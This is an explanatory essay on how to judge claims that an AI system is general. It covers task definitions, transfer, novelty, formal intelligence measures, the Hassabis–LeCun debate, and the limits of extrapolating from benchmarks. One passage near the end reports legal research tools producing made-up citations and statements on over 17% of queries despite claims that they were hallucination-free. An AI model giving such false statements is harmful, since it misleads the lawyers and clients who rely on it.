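# What counts as a new task: judging claims that an AI system is general

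## What a claim about generality says

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system general when it can do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks, and narrow when it can do only one or a few, like a chess program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as versatile as a person, but there is no agreed definition, and whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under five families of definitions, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence supported the claim under definitions based only on performance, but not under those based on learning efficiency or a full profile of mental abilities.

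Claims about generality are hard to judge partly because AI has no standard way to describe tasks. Thórisson, Bieger and Thorarensen (2016) pointed out in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that this matters most for general systems, which have to handle tasks whose details nobody can know beforehand. Without a shared description of the task, two people can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it did something new.

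### One claim, four readings

Suppose a company announces: "This system can learn new games." The sentence has at least four readings:

- The system can play a new level of a game it already knows.
- It can learn a new game that has the same controls and format as games it knows.
- It can learn any video game.
- It can learn any task at all, and games are just the example.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses Super Mario to show the difference between a new level and a new game. A player who learns what a mushroom does in one level can use that knowledge in the next. Skill at one running-and-jumping game also helps with another, but what carries over is more abstract. The paper reserves the term "novel game" for cases where the rules, mechanics, objects or objectives are initially unknown, hidden or changing, so a new level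 of a familiar game does not count. A large set of new games can still share one format. The 121 games used in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, 2025) have different rules, but all are grid-based board games related to tic-tac-toe or Connect Four.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how broadly one result can be generalized. It tests AI models on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. At each step, the model reads a description of the situation, picks from a list of actions, and sees what happens. It plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts, but the underlying rule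 stays the same.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23.0 points higher on its last few attempts than on its first few, on a normalized scale averaged across the games. This is good evidence that the model can learn new games in a fixed format. It is also relevant to the new-level reading, because the average includes games whose scenes change. However, Li and colleagues found that agents can learn more slowly in those games.

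The result doesn't show whether the model can play "any video game", because these games have no moving pictures, controller or time pressure. Li and colleagues preferred text because a score on a visual test also depends on how well the model processes images, but using text makes the test narrower. The result also doesn't show how the model would do on tasks outside games.

### Tasks, families and transfer

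A task is a goal in a given setting, with a rule for scoring how well a system reaches it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes a task as a pair, τ = (E, U), where E is the environment, which responds to the system's actions, and U is a function that turns the whole history of the interaction into a score. Changing either one makes a different task. For example, chess played to lose is a different task from ordinary chess because the scoring rule has changed, even though the board and pieces are the same.

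A task family is a set of tasks that share a format and structure, so that skill at some of them largely transfers to the rest. Shared skill is harder to check than a shared format. The 20 games of Learn2Play Bench have a common format, but whether practice at one helps with another is unknown, because the experiment measures improvement within each game and does not carry experience from one game to the next.

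The number of tasks also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) defines a task as a set of instances, with a separate distribution that gives the chance of drawing each instance. By that definition, Learn2Play Bench has 20 tasks. Someone who counted every reshuffled scene as a separate task could report a far larger number from the same software.

A task distribution specifies which tasks may be drawn and how likely each is. It matters because generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks a system can do or learn to do, extends beyond any particular list. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts average performance over a whole environment of tasks with a score on a fixed subset. In its example, engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who treats handball and badminton as the complete test ends up with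 a robot that excels at both and fails at polo.

Transfer is better performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues give the example of driving, where experience with one motor vehicle speeds up learning to drive others. Showing that the training caused the improvement requires a comparison. Majumdar compares a system that has practised on a sample of tasks with the same kind of system without that practice, and gives both the same resources on fresh tasks. A high score by the practised system would not by itself show transfer, since the system might have done equally well without the practice.

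Psychologists have argued about transfer in people for a century. They call transfer between closely related fields near and transfer between loosely related ones far. *Cognitive Training*, a review of that research, gives the examples of algebra helping with geometry (near) and algebra helping with Chinese (far). Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress on researchers who did not specify what kind of distance they meant. They proposed nine dimensions, and *A Special Issue Introduction*, on cognitive psychology in education, lists several of them, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed and the purpose. If a student learns statistics in a classroom and uses it at work two years later, the field is the same, but calling the transfer "near" or "far" doesn't show that the setting and purpose are different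 or that two years have passed.

### How many, how well and how different

People often confuse three questions about a system: how many tasks it does, how well it does them, and how different those tasks are from its training. The answers differ widely for OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It played excellently, but only one game, in a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. That game barely differed from what it had trained on, since its training covered 45,000 years of play, according to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

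Some published scales rate the number of tasks a system can do (breadth) separately from how well it does them (depth). The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one such scheme, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, which has two levels of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that breadth is a matter of degree and proposed five levels. A single average score combines breadth and depth. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

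The distance from training is harder to see in a score, and it is the main subject of a 2019 paper by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data. A program could store an enormous sample of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and respond to a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could play the game at a high level, yet it could not handle situations far from its stored examples. A high score therefore does not show whether a system adapts or looks up stored answers. Testing on more tasks does not show this either if the developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one.

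### New in what respect, and to whom

A task can be new in its surface, its rules, its goal or its format. Renaming the characters in a text game changes the surface. Making theft the way to get promoted changes the rules. Asking the player to get everyone else promoted changes the goal, and turning the text into moving pictures changes the format. Researchers in a program on novelty run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, made a finer list with eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, uses these levels.

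None of these lists settles how large a change has to be to count as new. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes an AI agent whose model of the world gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. A missile that flies 51 km is strictly speaking new, but it would probably make no difference to the agent.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) defines a state of the world as novel if it differs from every state in the agent's past experience by more than a threshold. How that difference is measured depends on the task, so anyone who calls something novel has to specify the experience, the task and the threshold.

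They tested the idea on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A controller tuned to the original simulation, with no ability to adjust, performed just as well after reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole. It performed worse when a steady sideways force acted on the cart. Success in an altered setting is therefore evidence of adaptation only where a system that did not adapt would have done worse.

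Ying and colleagues note that new games become familiar as AI systems gain experience with them, and they recommend using a process that keeps producing new games rather than a fixed set.

### Chollet's scale of generalization

Generalization, in Chollet's informal definition, is the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes three degrees of it.

Local generalization means handling new cases of a known kind. An example is a photo app that learns from many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the builders could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can walk into an unknown kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract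 features with anything met before. In 2019, Chollet knew of no examples outside biology. An everyday example would be a person who grew up without cars and learns to drive as an adult.

Chollet uses "generality" only for extreme generalization across the tasks of human life, whereas Dhar and colleagues use it for any degree of breadth. Two people using these different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a system is general even if they agree about what it can do.

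On this scale, playing a new level is local generalization. Learning a new game in the old format can count as broad generalization, but only if the rules differ enough that the best simple program for the old game would no longer be the best for the new one. A claim that a system can play "any video game" is a claim of broad generalization over a large domain. A claim that it can do "any task at all", read literally, goes beyond the scale to what Chollet calls universality, which he does not consider a reasonable goal. People do not have universality either, since they handle two-dimensional puzzles very well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

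His other distinction is about whose experience counts. System-centric generalization is success in situations the system itself has not encountered. The photo app qualifies even if its engineers studied thousands of similar pictures and designed the software around them. Developer-aware generalization is success on tasks neither the system nor the people who built it prepared for. The coffee robot would show it by working out how to use a type of coffee machine that came on the market after its engineers had finished.

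In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer knew the type of puzzle and could work out the method himself, so in Chollet's view the intelligence was the programmer's. Chollet designed his own puzzle test, ARC (later known as ARC-AGI), and kept a set of its puzzles private to rule this out.

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a walkthrough of a game that a model's developers have never heard of. The developers' ignorance therefore doesn't prove that the game is new to the system. Li and colleagues raise this problem with earlier tests that use published text games, and it is one reason they wrote their own.

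### What a claim has to state

Majumdar argues that a claim of generality without a task family, a task distribution, a performance measure and a resource budget is undefined, which is a stronger charge than calling it false. In plainer terms, a claim has to state four things:

1. the class of tasks, and in what respect and to whom they are new;
2. the quantifier: some, most or all tasks of that class;
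3. the performance standard;
4. the limits on preparation, time and tools.

One success is enough to show that a system can do "some" tasks in a class, while one failure refutes the claim that it can do "all" of them. If the class has no limits, no computer can do all of it, because it includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. If someone narrows the class until "all" becomes achievable, the claim's meaning depends mainly on how the class was narrowed. A claim about "most" tasks requires deciding how much each task counts. In Learn2Play Bench, each of the five hardest games counts three times as much as an ordinary one, so those five make up half of the overall score. Equal weights would be just as defensible and could give different totals.

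Many claims set the performance standard by comparison with people. Aguilera Briones observes that "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort they had. In the Learn2Play results, whether Claude Opus 5.5 did better than people depends on the humans chosen and the measure. Its average peak score was 80.1, below the top-ranked human result of 84.3 but above the averages for the top three (79.1) and top five (75.1). Over all attempts at the same games, it averaged 61.0, above the 53.5 for the top-ranked human result.

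Whether a system shows any learning can depend on the limits placed on its resources. Majumdar's budget covers computing power, memory, number of attempts, time and the use of outside tools. Bieger and colleagues likewise want measures of learning to relate the performance a system reaches to the time, knowledge and other resources it needs.

In Learn2Play Bench, the same model's results depended heavily on its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and gives it tools. Claude Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points in OpenCode, a harness with file and command-line tools, but its score fell by 5.1 points in a basic setup that erased its record after every attempt. Of these two setups, the claim "Claude Opus 5 can learn new games" is true only of the first.

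With all four parts in place, the company's announcement could become a claim the evidence supports: across 20 newly written text games, Claude Opus 5.5 running in OpenCode improves on average within five or ten attempts, and its average peak score is higher than the top three human players' average but lower than the best player's.

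## Formal measures and the weighting of tasks

Learn2Play Bench gives its five hardest games half of the total score. Combining results from many tasks into one number requires choosing how much each task counts, and that choice can determine which system ranks higher.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
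| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61, compared with 0.40 for B. With the last set, B leads by 0.40 to 0.30, and equal weights produce a tie. One agent would lead under every set of positive weights only if it did at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one.

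### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to fix the weights by a general principle comes from two AI theorists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
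- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, so it amounts to a task.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed "reference machine", an idealized computer that can run any program.
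- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. The weights cannot all be equal, because the set of environments, E, is infinite and the total would have no limit.

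Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An intelligent agent should guess 10, and weighting by simplicity means that such guesses earn a higher score on average.

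Under this formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it excels in one environment with a small weight and does badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that just keeps a table of which action paid best after each observation. They were unsure how people would compare with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

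The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which can differ from how hard it is. An environment with an intricate structure is complex, but it is trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The formula is a definition and cannot be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the total by running an agent in many randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

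*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. One difficulty is that the razor is advice about which explanation to believe, which does not imply that success in simple environments matters more. The formula gives tic-tac-toe far more weight than a hospital because a far shorter program can describe it, but few people would choose an AI system on that basis.

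### No free lunch

A natural alternative is to consider only a finite set of problems and weight them equally. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method does better than any other when results are averaged evenly over all possible problems of a given type.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof that all classification methods have the same error rate on unseen items when averaged over every possible labelling. Suppose a program has to label items as 0 or 1 and has seen the correct labels of some of them. Among all the labellings of the whole set that agree with those examples, exactly half give a particular unseen item a 0 and half give it a 1. Whatever the program guesses, it is therefore wrong half the time on average. With ten possible labels, every method is wrong 90% of the time on average.

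The proof assumes that every labelling is equally likely, so past examples provide no evidence about new ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations.

An average that weights all possible problems equally consists mostly of problems with no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that at most about one in 500 bit strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. The rest are practically indistinguishable from coin flips. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well.

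Some critics have used the no free lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure because it weights tasks unevenly. This is correct, but Lattimore and Hutter note that under some uneven weightings all methods still tie, so learning gives no advantage. They prove that some method beats guessing when the weights are based on simplicity, but call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

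The no-free-lunch theorems therefore allow for a system that learns a huge variety of real tasks, but they rule out any claim of general learning ability that assumes nothing about which tasks are likely to come up.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. Mathematicians can ignore that for many purposes, but here each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems and simple machines.

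Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. They describe an environment in which only the first action matters. One action leads to full reward forever and another to none. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. The other environments are still in the sum, but each has a thousandth of its former weight, about the same reduction as adding ten bits to its program.

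Any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes as close as desired to the top score on some reference machine. The proof uses a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another.

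Leike and Hutter built these machines to produce extreme results and call them unnatural, so their proof does not show that ordinary choices lead to absurd rankings. But there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program and that the standard machine can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

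They also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, one can construct an environment that gives high reward for its choices and low reward for its rival's. For a class of tasks this wide, no ranking of agents holds under all weights.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible tasks. His measure asks how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill, over a stated scope of tasks. In simplified form, a system's result on one task is:

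value of the task × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full measure averages this over the tasks in the scope and over the courses of training that could bring the system to a required level of skill. Chollet defines the terms using the shortest program that performs the task at that level, which he calls the solution.

- **Priors** are the share of the solution already present in the system before training. If engineers write chess openings into a program, those openings count as priors.
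- **Experience** is the share that the system could gain from its training data. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts, so repeating a chess position that it already remembers adds nothing.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the solution that is still missing from the shortest program that does best in training. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero. The system then earns no credit, however high its score.

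For example, two systems might reach the same skill at a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7. Their efficiencies are 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 and 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, so the first system is twice as efficient, although a test of final skill would show no difference.

The measure needs a scope because no learner is efficient over every possible task (the "no free lunch" result). It also needs a value for each task, and Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. Chollet recommends this scope because he thinks it is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

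This approach makes the choice of weights easier to see and challenge than Legg and Hutter's formula does, but a result holds only within its scope. The formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system.

### Evenness at equal difficulty

An average score over tasks doesn't show whether an agent fails because the tasks are hard or because they are of the wrong kind. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues address this by sorting tasks by difficulty and measuring how well an agent does at each level. They plot the results as a curve and derive two separate numbers from it. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is higher the more sharply the curve falls from success to failure.

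Two agents, C and D, attempt 100 tasks, with ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. C solves every task in the five easiest levels and nothing harder. D solves five tasks at every level. Both solve 50 tasks and have the same capability. C has the highest possible generality, because difficulty alone determines whether it succeeds. D's successes must depend on something else, such as the subject of the task.

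On this view, an agent can be general without being very capable, and a specialist can be highly capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured generality and capability in people, other animals and AI systems, and found that a high score on one did not always come with a high score on the other.

This approach shifts part of the weighting problem to how difficulty is measured. In the three-task example, agent A looks like a specialist if all the tasks are equally hard. But if task 1 is easy and the other two are very hard, A's scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 are close to what a general agent of modest ability would get, and B's even scores are the unusual ones. Difficulty for people may also be a poor guide to difficulty for machines, so an evaluator who measures difficulty by the share of people who fail a task could reach a different verdict from one who counts the steps the task requires.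 The choice of tasks still matters, since a battery of only word puzzles could make a word-puzzle specialist look perfectly general.

### The relativity of AGI

Majumdar includes all of these choices in his definition of AGI, which he writes as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent, T the task family, μ the task distribution, Π the performance measure and B the resource budget. The agent has to meet nine conditions.

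The breadth condition requires an AI system to reach a set score on most tasks drawn from the distribution, for example at least 0.7 on 95% of draws. The other core conditions require it to adapt within a task, transfer what it learned to new tasks, combine tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes. The last four conditions concern pursuing goals on its own, benefiting from tools, judging its own chances of success, and obeying constraints.

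Some of these conditions have odd effects. One requires that access to tools raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount. An agent that already did every task perfectly would fail this condition, because tools could not improve its average.

Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can qualify as an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. He proves it by picking a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, then putting all the probability on one or the other. This shows that breadth depends on the distribution. The proof is less convincing for the whole definition, because an agent that does well on a single task may not transfer knowledge or benefit from tools. It also does not show how much the verdict would vary across reasonable choices of distribution.

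A related theorem shows that the highest average score anyone can guarantee for every distribution over a finite list of tasks is the agent's score on its worst task. In the three-task example, that score is 0.1 for agent A and 0.4 for agent B.

In another theorem, Majumdar concludes that an arbitrarily small shift in the task distribution can make an agent stop qualifying as an AGI, but his proof needs a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of draws. An agent that never fails under the original distribution loses its status only if more than 5% of the probability moves to tasks it fails. An agent that already fails on 4% of draws can lose it after a shift of little more than 1%. The size of the shift needed therefore depends on how close the agent already was to the limit. His theorem against universal robustness has a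 similar gap, because the proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

The paper also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which limits what a program can compute about the behaviour of other programs. But the theorem applies to programs with no limit on their running time, and Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a strict time limit, an evaluator could in principle check an agent by running it on every task. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every agent, and tests may still give good evidence about a particular one.

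These objections do not refute the central result that whether a system counts as "general" depends on the task distribution. Majumdar also calls AGI timelines a category error. That criticism is fair for forecasts that do not specify the tasks, but not for those that state the tasks, the scoring and the limits.

### Are people general?

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun and three co-authors then argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that people are specialists who mistake their own range for generality. They argue that evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that people do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

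Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but ordinary computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

This example is about how well people do one task, but generality depends on how many tasks they can learn, so a person can be mediocre at a thousand things and still be general. Legg and Hutter used chess to make nearly the opposite point. They argued that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

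Chollet gives better evidence that people are specialized. People can find the shortest route through a small number of points on a map almost perfectly and very quickly, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. The two tasks look alike and people understand both, so their skill at the first seems to come from abilities that evolved for navigation. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved mainly for life on the savanna, and a fit person can also climb, swim and play basketball, but could not survive on the surface of Venus.

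Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he argued that human brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The distinction is sound. Failing at some tasks shows that people are not universal, and almost nobody claims that they are.

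The appeal to Turing machines is weaker, because it sets a very low bar. A laptop used only to play chess could run any program given unlimited time and memory, yet nobody would call the chess program general. A system that can carry out any procedure also may not be able to discover the right one from experience. Hassabis's claim is about learning, so it needs evidence about how much people learn in realistic amounts of time.

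Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but nearly all of those functions are patternless tables that no system could learn except by memorizing them. By this standard every finite system is a specialist, including any AI that might replace people as the model to aim for. The fraction is tiny because the count gives every function equal weight, the same assumption that the no free lunch theorems rely on.

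The paper also uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that specialized AI will beat general AI. The theorem does not support that, because a specialist has no advantage either when performance is averaged evenly over all tasks. The paper's second argument is that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others, but the paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure.

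They predict that, in practice, an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not fold proteins as well as a specialist. They make an exception for a system that sends each task to a specialized part suited to it. A user would still see that as one system that does both.

### Speed of adaptation as a measure

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of abilities and rewards learning over stored answers, as Chollet's measure does.

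Learning speed alone leaves out some of what Chollet's formula controls for. A system that was trained on a task may seem to learn it instantly, and a system whose engineers built in most of the solution has little left to learn. Speed also depends on the level of skill required. If one system scores 0.6 after 10 attempts and never improves further, while another needs 50 attempts but reaches 0.9, the first is faster for any target up to 0.6, but only the second reaches higher ones.

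The proposal also needs a way to choose and weigh tasks. It includes tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which it leaves undefined. It mentions economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions and says that the choice has little effect on its argument. But the choice would greatly affect the results. If the scores in the three-task example measured speed of learning, one definition of utility could rank agent A first and another could rank agent B first.

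## What success on a limited set of tasks can show

A test covers only a small part of what people mean by "general", however the tester chooses and weights the tasks. Claiming that a system can do a wide range of tasks therefore means extrapolating from the tasks it attempted to tasks nobody tested it on.

### Rival descriptions of the same scores

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to show why this step needs justification. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined "grue" to cover green things first examined before a certain date and blue things first examined after it. Until that date, every emerald examined is grue as well as green, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

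Reynolds (2026) applies the puzzle to AI in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant texts attached. It may have "general legal reasoning", or it may only be good at "answering questions with the text supplied". Both descriptions fit every score on the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on current law and the model has to find the cases itself. Another thousand questions with the text attached might not show which description is correct.

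Goodman's own solution was to prefer terms with a long record of successful predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". Other philosophers put more weight on causes. Reynolds asks only that testers state how they are extending a result, so that others can check it, and does not rely on any single criterion.

Past predictions using a term like "legal reasoning" are a risky guide to AI systems, because they were mostly about people. A law graduate who can answer hard questions about a text can usually learn to look one up, but an AI system might have the first ability without the second. Unlike Goodman's emerald examiners, testers don't have to wait for a future date to find out. They can remove the texts and see what happens.

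### Coverage and reach

Reynolds argues that testing more subjects widens a test's coverage without showing how far the result applies beyond what was tested. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning might have a general ability, or it might depend on conditions that all four tests share, such as a familiar format, overlap with its training data, inputs that never change, short tasks, or no need to deal with users. Testing a fifth subject under the same conditions wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, but testing one of the original subjects with a changing input could.

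Reynolds accepts that linked studies can extend a claim step by step. One study might show, across several independently built systems, that benchmark scores predict defects in draft legal memos. A second might show how many of those defects remain after a lawyer reviews the drafts. Together they can support predicting defects in the final memos from benchmark scores, but only if the studies match on the system, the kinds of cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period, or someone shows that the differences don't matter.

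He gives an invented example of two sound results that do not connect:

- A model correctly answers 90% of legal questions with the text supplied.
- Lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos drafted by a research tool.

Neither study tests whether the tool overlooks important cases. If the tool misses a controlling case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, 20% of the final memos are defective even though both results are true.

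Links can also fail when the studies match. Suppose reviewers catch an average of 90% of draft defects across all systems. Suppose also that the systems with the best benchmark scores mostly leave out cases, an error reviewers tend to miss, while weaker systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch. The 90% average then overstates how much review helps the best systems.

Something similar has happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up or false statements) because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. A later evaluation, which Reynolds cites, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each produced hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

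A law firm can also test the complete tool on a sample of its own requests instead of inferring its performance from the benchmark. Good results can justify using the tool for those requests, but they do not confirm that the benchmark measured general legal reasoning.

### Benchmarks that claim to cover everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier criticism of broad claims based on fixed tests. It compares such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has rooms for things such as carrots and things that can tickle you, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

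Their two main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether AI systems still had room to improve. All the tasks they kept involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet was much larger, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

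Even so, people drew broad conclusions from such tests. In January 2021, Microsoft called one model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE had eight tasks, four of which were question answering.

Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing errors, building test items systematically, or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. They don't think that adding more tasks to a benchmark would help show whether a system is general.

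Their criticism of how developers chose the tasks is convincing. Their point that every benchmark is finite is weaker by itself, because a finite sample can be informative about a much larger group. Pollsters can learn about a whole country from a thousand people if they select them by a suitable random method. GLUE's tasks were not chosen by a comparable method, so its average score does not estimate performance on any larger set of language tasks. The measure of generality that Dhar and colleagues propose also requires a representative sample of tasks from the task distribution.

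### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a tester does have a task distribution, draws n tasks from it independently, and the system succeeds at all of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no failures, the approximate bound is 15% for 20 tasks (the exact figure is 13.9%) and 1% for 300 tasks. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

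It takes many tasks to show that an AI system is highly reliable. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure how long a task an AI can complete 99% of the time. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% of them were broken, even a perfect system could score only 98%.

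A few failures noticeably raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In a worked example with 200 cases, Reynolds gives an upper bound of 2.35% for one failure and 3.11% for two. A buyer who can tolerate a failure rate of up to 3% would have enough evidence with one failure but not with two.

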